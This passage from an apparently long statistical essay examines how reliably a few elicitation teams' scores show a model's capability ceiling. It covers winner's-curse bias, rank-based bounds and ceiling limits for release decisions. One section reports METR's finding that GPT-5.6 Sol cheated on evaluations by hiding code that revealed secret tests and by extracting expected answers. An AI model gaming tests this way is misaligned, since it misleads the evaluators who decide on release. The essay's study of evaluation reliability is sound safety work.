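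Noise also matters less when the entrants are far apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, ran eight agents three times each and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last every time, and only neighbours in the middle of the ranking swapped places. But those agents used different models, and their average scores ranged from 12% to 36%. Teams using similar methods on one model may score much closer to each other.

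### Subtracting the noise from the spread

If luck is unrelated to skill, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the noise. We can therefore estimate the real differences between teams by subtraction. Suppose the observed scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and the noise has one of 4.9. The real differences then have a standard deviation of

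√(6² − 4.9²) ≈ 3.5 points.

The variance of the true scores is 12, a third of the observed variance of 36. If skill and noise are both normally distributed, we should expect about a third of any team's lead over the average to be real. The top-scoring of five teams will, on average, score 7.0 points above the mean, but we should expect its true score to be about 2.3 points above. The team with the highest true score, which may not be the winner, should have a true score 4.0 points above the mean on average.

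The 4.9 points of noise include luck in the choice of tasks, which adds nothing to the spread between teams if they all face the same tasks and find the same ones hard. Subtracting all of that noise would then make the teams look nearly equal when they aren't. If the only noise that separates the teams is a run-to-run variation of 2.5 points, the real differences have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, and the winner's true lead is about 5.8 points instead of 2.3. Each team can measure its run-to-run noise by repeating its evaluation a few times on the same tasks.

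Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tried this kind of subtraction on real data. A language model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and a program kept the best-scoring one if it beat the current version. They estimated the noise from how differently two versions did on the same items, subtracted it from the observed spread, and reduced the winners' leads accordingly. With 16 test items, the winners' measured leads differed from their leads on separate items by an average of 5.0 points. The correction brought the two averages within 0.6 points of each other, though the estimates from single experiments were imprecise.

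With only five teams, the result can be badly wrong. If the teams are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, there is still a 20% chance that their scores will have a standard deviation of 6 points or more. Subtracting the noise variance would then give a standard deviation in skill of at least 3.5 points, when the true value is zero.

### The number of entrants and the size of the test

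*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023, revised 2026) examines the same bias in machine-learning contests. In one example, 1,000 programs each guess the results of 20 coin flips. A single program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 90% right, but there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will.

They then calculated the highest observed accuracy among classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) that each have a true accuracy of 90% and make errors independently.

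| Classifiers | Test items | Average best accuracy | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 91.35% | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 91.73% | 1.73 |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 91.96% | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 92.94% | 2.94 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 90.96% | 0.96 |

Multiplying the number of classifiers by fifty increases the overstatement by less than half, while making the test ten times larger cuts it by two thirds. For elicitation, a small test is therefore usually a bigger problem than a large number of set-ups. If five equally good set-ups had a true score of 90%, the winning score would overstate it by about 3.5 points on a test of 100 tasks, but by only about 0.6 points on 3,000.

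These figures are close to a worst case. When Møllersen and Holsbø let the classifiers differ in skill and tend to succeed on the same items, the overstatement for 1,000 classifiers and 3,000 items fell from 1.73 points to 1.01. They also considered this kind of luck an unlikely explanation for the winning score in a contest to identify diseases of cassava leaves, because the winner was so far ahead of thousands of other teams.

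Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the top scores on 14 language-model benchmarks are overstated. Their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, which they estimate is 0.9 points too high. Both entries ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in different agent software, much as two elicitation teams would. A third entry with the same model scored 76.8%, but 500 tasks are too few to rank it reliably below the other two. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. They treated the published answers as fixed, so they did not measure how the scores would change if each agent ran again.

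The winning score may also be the highest of far more than five runs. If each of the five teams tries 20 equally good set-ups on the scored tasks and submits its highest result, the winning score is the highest of 100 runs. With run-to-run noise of 2.5 points, this raises the overstatement from 2.9 points to about 6. The risk is greatest when teams tune on very few tasks. When Hu and Tang's program chose between versions on 16 items, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on separate ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

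### False successes

False successes also inflate scores, as when an unintended shortcut raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the program-crashing tasks. Taking the highest score makes this worse, because a team with false successes is more likely to win. Suppose all the teams have a true score of 60%, and each has a 10% chance of undetected false successes that raise its score to 95%. The chance that the winning score is false is 41% with five teams and 65% with ten.

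In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported how much this can matter even for one team. It was measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

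| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

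METR also believes that the agent software's prompts and the task wording can affect how often a model cheats. If several teams had tested GPT-5.6 Sol and counted every pass, the contest would have favoured whichever team's prompts encouraged the most cheating.

### Rerunning the winner

Retesting the winner's unchanged set-up in fresh runs, on tasks that no team has seen, gives a score that is right on average, because any luck that helped it win doesn't affect the new runs. Xu and colleagues did something similar by choosing each benchmark's leader on half the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The leaders' scores differed between the halves by an average of 2.38 points.

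Repeating runs on the same tasks reduces run-to-run noise, but reducing the noise from the choice of tasks requires new tasks. In the example where the choice of tasks contributes 3.0 points of noise and run-to-run variation 3.9, ten runs on the same 100 tasks reduce the run-to-run part to 1.2 points but leave the other 3.0 unchanged. The second test also has to be large enough. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the gains their experiments reported, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

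A rerun of the winner will tend to score slightly below the best team's true score, because the winner is sometimes not the best team. With the 6-point spread and 4.9 points of noise, the winner's true score averages 1.7 points less than the best team's. Van Hasselt proves that choosing on one sample and scoring on another never overstates the best true score on average, and notes that for most problems of interest no method is exactly right in every case. I think this underestimate is acceptable, since evaluators already treat the result as a lower bound.

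Retesting the top three teams is another option, but reporting the highest of the three new scores would bring back some of the bias. Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* by freezing a shortlist of set-ups and repeatedly splitting a fresh pool of tasks in two. They use one part to decide how much weight each set-up gets and the other to score the result, then average the scores over the splits.

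If the model really solved 66 tasks, it can solve those 66, however lucky the run. But evaluators usually want to know how it would do on other tasks, and 66% is too high an estimate for those.

A misuser may also be able to try each task several times, in which case the evaluation should allow it. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. If a misuser can tell which attempt worked, 52.9% is the relevant score, and a rerun should also allow five attempts per task. Reporting the best of several complete runs would understate what this misuser could achieve, since none of the agent's ten runs scored above 37%.

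Rerunning does little to catch false successes, because a set-up that exploits a scoring bug will probably exploit it again. New tasks will expose memorised answers, but not a fault in the scoring program that affects every task. Somebody has to read the records of the winning runs and check how the model got its answers. It is better to check the leading teams' successes this way before ranking them, because if the winner is disqualified, the runner-up will need the same check.

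## What three to ten scores can establish

An evaluator who doesn't know F can't calculate its tail exponent or the expected shortfall. But if the teams are independent draws from F, a few statements hold for every continuous F. They are mostly about ranks, such as what share of teams would do worse than the winner and how likely the next team is to beat the winner. We assume each score is the team's true score, with no measurement noise.

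### The share of teams that the winner beats

Replace each team's score X with F(X), the share of the population that the team beats, and call this the team's position. Positions are evenly spread between 0 and 1 whatever the shape of F, because 90% of teams have a position below 0.9, 50% have one below 0.5, and so on. The winner's position is at most u only if all n positions are, so

P(F(M_n) ≤ u) = u^n

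Setting this equal to 0.05 gives u = 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.74 for ten teams. In 95% of repetitions of the whole exercise, the best of ten teams would beat at least 74% of the population. The runner-up is at or below u if at most one team is above u, which has probability n·u^(n−1) − (n−1)·u^n. An evaluator who suspects that the top score is a false success can use this second formula.

| | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
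|---|---|---|---|
| Share the winner beats on average | 75% | 83% | 91% |
| Share the winner beats with 95% confidence | at least 37% | at least 55% | at least 74% |
| Share the runner-up beats with 95% confidence | at least 14% | at least 34% | at least 61% |
| Chance that the winner is above the 95th percentile | 14% | 23% | 40% |

The runner-up's figures also apply to the range between the lowest and highest scores. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) gives the distribution of the share of a population that lies between any two ranked observations, and it doesn't depend on F. With five teams, we can be 95% confident only that this range covers at least 34% of the population.

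An evaluator needs 59 teams to be 95% confident that the winner is above the 95th percentile, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95^n is at most 0.05. Samuel Wilks introduced limits of this kind in 1941, according to *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026), and nuclear engineers have used them since the early 1990s. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to 21 pieces of nuclear waste, the most radioactive of which measured 157 becquerels per square centimetre. With 95% confidence, at most 13.3% of all the pieces exceed that level. The method gives no limit on how far those pieces exceed it.

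The same is true of team scores. If scores span 40 points, a score higher than 74% of the population is about 10 points below the ceiling when α = 1 and about 31 points below it when α = 5.

The formula is more useful when an evaluator has fixed a danger threshold in advance. Suppose a company decides that a score of 80% would make a model too dangerous to release, and none of ten independent teams reaches it. With 95% confidence, at most 26% of teams in the population would reach 80%. With five teams the limit is 45%, and with three it is 63%.

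Real scores can tie, and then "beats" has to become "equals or beats". The winner's 74% also doesn't include kinds of team that never enter.

### The chance that another team does better

If one more team joins n others, it beats them all with probability 1/(n + 1), because each team is equally likely to come first. If m more teams join, the best of all n + m is one of the newcomers with probability

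m/(n + m)

Sabhapandit proves the one-team case by integrating over positions, which removes F from the calculation altogether.

| Further teams | After 3 teams | After 5 teams | After 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 17% | 9% |
| 10 | 77% | 67% | 50% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

If the 1,000 are misusers instead of teams, and their scores come from the same distribution, at least one of them will almost certainly beat the best of five teams. Doubling the number of teams to ten hardly changes this. An evaluator would need 1,000 teams to have an even chance that none of the 1,000 misusers beats the best team's score.

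The best score would also rise more than once. With continuous scores, the expected number of new records is the sum of the new teams' chances of setting one. For the thousand teams after the first five, that is 1/6 + 1/7 + … + 1/1,005, or about 5.2. Each improvement might be 10 points or a tenth of a point.

These probabilities are averages over the scores the first n teams might have got. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates this with a simulation of 1,000 samples of 59 values each. The highest value in a sample exceeded the highest in the previous sample about half the time, as the formula predicts when m and n are both 59. But only 234 of the 1,000 samples exceeded the highest value in one starting sample, because that value was unusually high. An evaluator with a single set of scores can't tell whether its top score is unusually high, so the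 average is the best available figure.

### The gap between first and second place

To estimate how many points another team would add, we need the scores themselves, not just their ranks. The simplest estimate uses only the top spacing, D, which is the difference between the best and second-best scores.

Suppose the n teams report in random order, and consider the last one. It is the best team with probability 1/n. If it is, it raises the best score from the runner-up's score to its own, a gain of D. Otherwise it adds nothing. The order of reporting is unrelated to the scores, so for any given set of n scores the last team adds D/n on average. Averaging again over all the sets of scores that might have occurred gives

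E[M_n − M_(n−1)] = E[D]/n

So D/n is an unbiased estimate of how much the nth team was expected to raise the best score. If five teams score 61%, 64%, 70%, 72% and 77%, the top spacing D is 5 points, and the estimate for the fifth team is 1 point. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of F and allows ties.

Evaluators would rather know what the next team will add. Each added team is expected to gain less than the one before, so the expected gain from the nth team is an upper bound on the expected gain from the next. D/n is an unbiased estimate of that bound, but D may be far too small in any one exercise, so D/n is not itself an upper bound.

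The error is usually large. If scores are spread evenly between 50% and 90%, the fifth team is expected to raise the best score by 1.33 points, and the sixth by 0.95. But in the middle 90% of cases, the gap between the top two of five scores ranges from 0.4 to 18 points, so the estimate ranges from 0.08 to 3.6 points.

Adding teams doesn't make the estimate proportionally more precise, because there is still only one top spacing. The standard example is a population in which high scores become rarer at an exponential rate. *The location of the largest exponential spacing and Euler's generalized pentagonal numbers* (2026) starts from the known distribution of the gaps between such scores. The top spacing has the same distribution for three draws as for a thousand, and its standard deviation equals its mean. If two evaluators each ran the exercise on this population, there would be an 18% chance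 that one's top spacing was at least ten times the other's.

The gap between the top two teams' scores is therefore poor evidence of how much another team would raise the best score.

### Estimating the best of fewer teams

The scores below the best one are informative too. From n scores, we can estimate the expected best score among any smaller number of teams, k, and see how the estimate rises as k grows.

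Machine-learning researchers worked out how to do this for hyperparameter searches, where each draw is a training run. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers should report how the expected best result depends on the number of runs, because which of two methods is better can depend on that number. In one of their tests, a simple text classifier did better when each method got fewer than ten runs, and a neural network did better with more.

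Their estimator treats the n observed scores as if they were the whole population. It imagines drawing k scores from the list, putting each one back before drawing the next, and averages the highest. If X_(j) is the jth-lowest score, its weight in the average is

(j/n)^k − ((j−1)/n)^k

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that this estimate is too low on average for any k above 1, unless all scores are the same. This happens because the same score can come up twice, which leaves fewer than k different scores to choose the best from.

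Tang and colleagues' alternative doesn't put the scores back. It takes every possible group of k different teams, notes the best score in each group, and averages them. The weight on X_(j) becomes

C(j−1, k−1)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k teams from n. X_(j) is the best in a group when the other k − 1 members all come from the j − 1 lower-scoring teams, and there are C(j−1, k−1) ways to choose them. The average is unbiased because each group is itself a set of k independent draws from F.

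The top-spacing estimate is the last step of this curve, from n − 1 teams to n. There are n possible groups of n − 1 teams. The winner has the best score in all of them except the one that leaves it out, where the runner-up has the best score. The average best score for n − 1 teams is therefore D/n below the winner's score, where D is the gap between the winner and the runner-up.

In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared both estimators with a third estimator of their own. They used simulated samples of 30 scores, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 7 points. The unbiased estimator varied most from sample to sample, and the third varied least but was the most biased. The 2019 estimator had the smallest average squared error. In a test on real results from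 two text classifiers, the unbiased estimator also led to the wrong choice of classifier more often than the other two did. Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend the 2019 estimator, although it is biased.

That recommendation may not hold for a handful of teams near a ceiling. For five teams whose scores are spread evenly over 40 points, the unbiased estimate of the expected best of five is the observed best score, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5.6 points. The 2019 estimate varies slightly less, but it is 2.8 points too low on average, which brings its typical error to 6.1 points. The unbiased estimator also seems better for elicitation, where the aim is to avoid understating what a model can do.

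The choice of estimator matters less than which runs happen to be sampled. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared two text classifiers using 25 training runs for each. The second classifier overtook the first after 13 runs according to one estimator and after 20 according to the other. With a different sample of 25 runs, it never overtook the first under either estimator.

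### A flat curve and a climbing one

The estimators give very different curves when applied to the scores from the two March 2025 competitions. The table shows the estimated number of challenges that the best of one to four agents would solve.

| | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI vs. Humans* (of 20), unbiased | 17.4 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| *Cyber Apocalypse* (of 62), unbiased | 7.5 | 12.2 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
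| *Cyber Apocalypse* (of 62), 2019 estimator | 7.5 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.1 |

In *AI vs. Humans* the curve is almost flat after two agents. Four of the seven agents in Palisade's list solved 19 challenges, so any group of four includes at least one of them. Adding the team that the list seems to omit would hardly change the curve. In *Cyber Apocalypse* the second agent adds 4.7 challenges, the third 4.1 and the fourth 3.8, so the curve shows little sign of levelling off.

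A test with too few hard tasks will flatten the curve whatever the models can do, so the two curves don't establish that the first contest had nearly exhausted what the models could do and the second had not. Suppose five set-ups differ only in how hard a task they can manage, and they solve 55, 62, 70, 78 and 90 of 100 tasks. The estimated best rises from 71 with one team to 79.6, 84.4, 87.6 and 90 with two, three, four and five. If the 30 hardest tasks are removed, the same set-ups solve 55, 62, 70, 70 and 70 of the remaining 70, and the estimated best is 65.4 with one team, 69.2 with two and 70 with three or more. The curve now looks as if three teams were enough, although the teams and the model haven't changed.

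*AI vs. Humans* probably worked like the shorter test, since Petrov and Volkov themselves describe its challenges as saturated.

The climbing curve is no more reliable. Without CAI, the three Palisade agents' scores of 5, 3 and 2 would have given a curve of 3.3, 4.3 and 5.0, which appears to be starting to level off, and a top-spacing estimate of two thirds of a challenge. CAI solved 15 more challenges than the best Palisade agent. The formulas assume independent draws, but Palisade's three agents shared a weakness, so together they gave little more information than one draw. If we count only each organisation's best agent, the curve has two points, 12.5 and 20.

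Extending a curve beyond the number of observed scores makes its estimates worse. The 2019 formula accepts any k, so it can be used to predict the best of twenty agents in *Cyber Apocalypse*. It gives 19.95 challenges, just under the observed best of 20, because it assumes that no score above the highest observed one is possible. Dodge and colleagues warned in 2019 that the curve "will appear to asymptote" and made no claim about results beyond the number of runs they had observed.

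Public leaderboards could supply more set-ups for a single model, but they tend to show only the successful ones. The three Claude Opus 4.5 entries on SWE-bench Verified scored 79.2%, 79.2% and 76.8%. The estimated best score is 78.4% for one set-up and 79.2% for two or three, so the curve is flat again. But these entries are from the top of the ranking. Teams that did badly with the same model may not have submitted results, and including them would make the curve start lower and rise for longer.

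### How wide the population's spread might be

Many of the earlier calculations need the population's standard deviation, σ, and a few scores are a poor guide to it. If F is normal and the n scores have a sample standard deviation of s, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives 95% intervals for σ:

| Teams | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
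| 3 | 0.52s | 6.3s |
| 5 | 0.60s | 2.9s |
| 10 | 0.69s | 1.8s |

If five teams' scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 3.6 to 17 points. The best of five teams is expected to score 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected lead could be anywhere from 4 to 20 points. The range for the standard deviation extends much further above 6 than below it because a small sample easily misses the extremes of a population. Agreement among three teams is therefore especially weak evidence that other teams would get similar scores.

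Even these wide intervals depend on F being normal. Suppose one team in twenty would find a technique that raises its score from 50% to 90%, and the rest would score 50%. The true standard deviation is then 8.7 points. But there is a 77% chance that none of five teams finds the technique. In that case they all score 50%, so s is zero and the interval runs from zero to zero.

About ten scores are too few for a statistical test to settle whether F is normal. Blatman and colleagues make this point about radiation measurements, and they also simulated what happens when normality is wrongly assumed. They drew small samples from a skewed distribution, in which high values were more common than under a normal curve, and used a fitted normal curve to estimate the chance of exceeding a threshold. The true chance was 5%. With ten measurements, the estimate was too low in 68% of samples. A more careful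 version, which allowed for uncertainty in the mean and standard deviation, gave an estimate that was too low in 17% of samples of ten and 25% of samples of thirty. The error became more frequent with more data because the allowance for uncertainty shrank while the assumed curve was still wrong.

### Confidence bands for any distribution

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate uncertainty without assuming a shape for F. It draws many new samples from the observed scores, with replacement, and measures the variation between them. This works for many averages but not for the best score, because no resample can contain a score higher than the observed best. Tang and colleagues tested it on samples of 50 simulated training runs. Intervals that should have contained the expected best of twenty runs 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time.

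With five teams, the bootstrap interval can do even worse. If scores are spread evenly, there is a 40% chance that the observed best of five is lower than the expected best of five. The interval can't extend above the observed best, so it always misses in those cases. A nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the expected best at most 60% of the time.

A valid method exists, but its answers are very wide. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the share of observed scores at or below x can be from the true share, F(x), for every x at once. With 95% confidence, the difference is nowhere more than

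√(ln 40 / 2n)

The margin is 78 percentage points for three teams, 61 for five and 43 for ten. An exact calculation for small samples reduces these figures only to 71, 56 and 41. If five of ten teams score 70% or less, the share of the population of teams that would do so is between 9% and 91%, even with the exact calculation. An evaluator would need about 185 teams to reduce the margin to 10 points.

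Lourie and colleagues use a different band that is narrower near the top, the part that most affects the best score. They base it on the distribution of each ranked team's position, the same idea that gave the 74% for ten teams. They then raise the limits on F to the power k to get limits for the best of k runs. They prefer to limit the median of the best score instead of its mean, because a tiny chance of a very high score can change the mean a lot. The method assumes independent draws, and its coverage is exact only when scores are continuous.

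Using only the winner's position, ten scores show with 95% confidence that a new team has at least a 74% chance of scoring no higher than the observed best. Two new teams both stay at or below it with probability at least 0.74² = 0.55, so the median of the best of two new teams is no higher than the observed best. For three new teams the figure is 0.74³ = 0.41, which is less than half, so the scores put no upper limit on the median of the best of three other than the test's maximum score. Five scores give an upper limit only on the median for a single new team. Three scores don't give even that, because there is a 12.5% chance that all three teams are from the bottom half of the population, and 95% confidence allows only 5%.

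Lourie and colleagues' confidence bands stop giving an upper limit sooner, because they have to hold for the whole curve at once. In their experiments, putting an upper limit on the best of k runs took about 6.25 times k observed runs, even at 80% confidence. By this rule, an evaluator would need about 63 teams to put an upper limit on what the best of ten typically achieves.

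## Why three to ten scores cannot locate the ceiling

About 63 teams would be enough to put an upper limit on what the best of ten typically achieves. But no number of teams is enough to put an upper limit on the ceiling unless we assume something about the shape of F. The ceiling depends on the best teams in the population, however rare, and a contest can easily miss all of them.

### A team too rare to take part

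Suppose no team in a population would score above 70%. If a small share of the teams, ε, is replaced with teams that would score 100%, the ceiling rises to 100%, but an evaluator can notice the change only if one of the new teams takes part. The probability that none of the n participating teams is new is (1 − ε)^n. With ten teams, this is 60% if ε is 5%, 90% if it is 1%, and 99% if it is 0.1%.

Suppose someone has a method that turns n scores into an upper limit, U, and for every possible F, U is at or above the ceiling at least 95% of the time. In the changed population the ceiling is 100%, so U can be below 100% at most 5% of the time. But with probability (1 − ε)^n, the changed population behaves exactly like the original one, so

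(1 − ε)^n · P(U < 100% in the original population) ≤ 0.05

With ten teams, the method can give a limit below 100% in at most 8.4% of contests in the original population if ε = 5%, and in at most 5.5% if ε = 1%. The inequality has to hold for every ε above zero, so the true maximum is 5%. The method must therefore give a limit of at least 100% in at least 95% of contests, even though no team in the original population could beat 70%.

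An evaluator could do as well by ignoring the scores and rolling a twenty-sided die, reporting a limit of 0% if it lands on 20 and 100% otherwise. This rule is right at least 95% of the time for any F, and no valid method gives a limit below 100% more often. Adding teams doesn't help, because we can choose a smaller ε. If ε is one in a million, a thousand teams would all miss the ceiling with probability 99.9%.

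Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the classic result of this kind, for the mean, in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) restates it, if values can be arbitrarily large, a confidence interval for the mean that is valid for every distribution has infinite expected length. *A New Approach to Tests and Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2014) adapts the result to bands around the whole of F and gets the same factor of (1 − ε)^n.

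A scale that stops at 100% solves the problem for the mean but not for the ceiling. If 1% of teams move from anywhere on the scale to 100%, the mean rises by at most one point, but the ceiling can rise by 30 points, as in the example, or more.

Lower limits on the ceiling don't have this difficulty, because the best true score is never above the ceiling. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, found the same asymmetry in other problems. For example, data can justify 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, because another peak may be too small to show up.

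### What a uniform distribution buys

To get an upper limit below 100% more often, an evaluator has to rule out some populations in advance. For example, if five teams score 41, 48, 53, 58 and 62, the evaluator could assume that the population's scores are spread evenly up to the ceiling.

The best score is then, on average, as far below the ceiling as it is above the second-best score. The top two scores differ by 4 points, so the estimated ceiling is 66.

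We get a higher estimate if we also assume that the even spread starts at zero. The best score is then an average of five gaps above zero, so one gap is about 62/5 = 12.4 points and the estimated ceiling is 74. For an upper limit, we use the fact that all five scores are below a fraction u of the ceiling with probability u^5. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% limit of

62 × 0.05^(−1/5) = 113

which is no limit at all on a test that stops at 100%.

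Palaeontologists use this calculation to estimate how long before its oldest known fossil a group of species began. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* gives both formulas for groups that are still alive, where the present day serves as our zero. For extinct groups, neither end of the range is known, and the exponent becomes −1/(n − 1). If we make the same change, we no longer need to assume that team scores start at zero, and the 95% limit becomes 41 + 21 × 0.05^(−1/4) = 85, where 21 is the range of the five scores.

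The limit falls from 113 to 85 when we stop assuming that scores start at zero. That assumption was doubtful, because if it were true and the best score were 62, the other four teams would all score 41 or more only 1.3% of the time. But five scores are too few to confirm that scores are spread evenly between two unknown ends, and many other distributions would fit them equally well.

Very small samples give weak limits even when the fossil finds are random. According to *Recent progress in paleontological methods for dating the Tree of Life*, the 95% interval for a species' time span is nearly 29 times the observed range with only two finds. With 300 finds, it extends the observed range by 1%.

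### The Robson–Whitlock limit

In 1964, Robson and Whitlock published a limit that assumes less about F. The scores need to be evenly spread only between the runner-up and the ceiling, and can have any distribution below that.

Given the runner-up's score, the best score is equally likely to fall anywhere between that score and the ceiling. The ceiling is more than k top spacings above the best score only if the best score fell in the lowest 1/(k + 1) of that range, which has probability 1/(k + 1). Adding 4 top spacings to the best score therefore gives an 80% upper limit on the ceiling, adding 9 gives a 90% limit and adding 19 gives a 95% limit. For the five scores, these limits are 78, 98 and 138.

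The same reasoning works for any tail exponent α. The chance that the ceiling is within k top spacings of the best score is

(k/(k + 1))^α

For 95% confidence, the multiplier k rises from 19 when α = 1 to about 38 when α = 2 and about 97 when α = 5. The best single estimate changes too. The expected shortfall in the power-law family is exactly α times the expected top spacing, so we add 4, 8 or 20 points to the best score. For the five scores this gives:

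| | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated ceiling | 66 | 70 | 82 |
| 80% limit | 78 | 96 | 150 |
| 90% limit | 98 | 136 | 250 |
| 95% limit | 138 | 216 | 450 |

Only three of the nine limits are below 100%, and none of those is at 95% confidence.

The multiplier doesn't depend on the number of teams, so extra teams help only by narrowing the gap between the two highest scores. If scores are spread evenly over 40 points, the 95% limit is on average 127 points above the best score with five teams and 69 points above it with ten. It takes 75 teams to bring that average down to 10 points.

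The limit can also be erratic in a large sample because it uses only two scores. *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* (McCrea, Cheale and colleagues, 2024) describes a test based on the Robson–Whitlock method that uses only the latest sightings of a species. *Retreat and extinction of the Late Pleistocene cave bear* applied this test and six other methods to 207 dated remains. For three slightly different versions of the data, the test's latest plausible extinction dates were 25,474, 9,462 and 8,788 years ago. The results of five of the other six methods changed by less than 2,000 years.

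### Five sightings of a seal

*Missing and presumed lost* (Smith and Solow, 2012) shows how much an assumption about the tail can matter with only five observations. The modern record of the Caribbean monk seal consists of sightings in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. Smith and Solow asked whether the gap from 1952 to 2011 was long enough to conclude that the species was extinct. The date of extinction corresponds to the ceiling, and the last sighting corresponds to the best score.

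If people had kept sighting a surviving population at a constant rate, the probability that all four sightings after 1915 would fall by 1952 is (37/96)^4 = 0.022, low enough to infer that the seal was extinct by the usual 5% standard. If the sighting rate was declining exponentially, as it might in a shrinking population, the probability is 0.17, which doesn't meet that standard.

Smith and Solow point out that nothing in the record suggests a decline before 1952, so they consider that assumption questionable. They also say that it is hard to assess how the sighting rate behaves from the sightings alone. An evaluator with five team scores has the same difficulty with α.

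Methods that estimate the tail from the data need many more than ten observations, and they still need assumptions. *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022) studies distributions with no ceiling, whose high values become rarer roughly as a power law. It proves that no interval for the exponent can be both as short as possible and valid across a broad family of such distributions. To get a usable interval, it limits how far the tail may depart from an exact power law.

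*A general estimator for the right endpoint* (2014) uses the lifetimes of very old women to put an upper limit on the human lifespan without estimating the exponent. But that limit relies on large-sample results for tails with α above 2, which the paper describes as the most common in practice. If elicitation scores have such tails too, the limits for α = 1 are too low.

### Why closely bunched scores are weak evidence

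When several teams get nearly the same score, it does not necessarily mean that they have reached the ceiling. A smaller top spacing gives a lower Robson–Whitlock limit, but only for a fixed α, and a high α can itself cause scores to bunch.

Compare two populations whose scores both span 40 points:

| | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 11.5 points | 5.6 points |
| Average gap between the top two of five teams | 6.7 points | 5.2 points |
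| Expected shortfall with five teams | 6.7 points | 26 points |

Scores in the population with α = 5 are more closely bunched, and its best team falls about four times as far short of the ceiling. When near-ceiling scores are rare, most teams cluster far below the ceiling.

The same thing happens when a high score depends on one technique. If none of the five teams finds it, their scores reflect only the small differences between ordinary set-ups. Teams that rely on the same published methods will also get similar scores, wherever the ceiling is.

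Ties are an extreme case. Four agents in Palisade's list for *AI vs. Humans* tied at 19 challenges, so the gap between the top two scores is zero and the Robson–Whitlock limit is 19 at any confidence level. The method assumes continuous scores, but a test with 20 tasks can't measure differences smaller than one task.

### When no team crosses the danger threshold

A company deciding whether to release a model may only need to know whether anyone could push the model past a danger threshold, not exactly where the ceiling is. Suppose the threshold is 80% and every team scores below it.

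At 95% confidence, up to 63% of the population could still exceed the threshold after three teams have all failed to. This limit falls to 45% after five teams have failed and 26% after ten. Reducing it to 1% would take 299 teams, and reducing it to 0.1% would take 2,995.

These are upper limits, and the true share may be zero, but no number of failures can prove that without further assumptions. Even a small share matters, because there may be far more misusers than teams.

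These limits are the same for a best score of 62% as for one of 79%, even though 62% seems more reassuring. We again have to assume something about the tail to use the distance to the threshold. With the five invented scores, the threshold is 18 points, or 4.5 top spacings, above the best score. The Robson–Whitlock reasoning then gives 82% confidence that the ceiling is below 80% if α = 1, 67% if α = 2 and 37% if α = 5. A company that requires 95% confidence wouldn't get it in any of these cases.

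### Evidence from earlier models

Evaluators usually know something about a model beyond its scores. They may have tested similar models, and they can express what they learned as a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before seeing the new scores.

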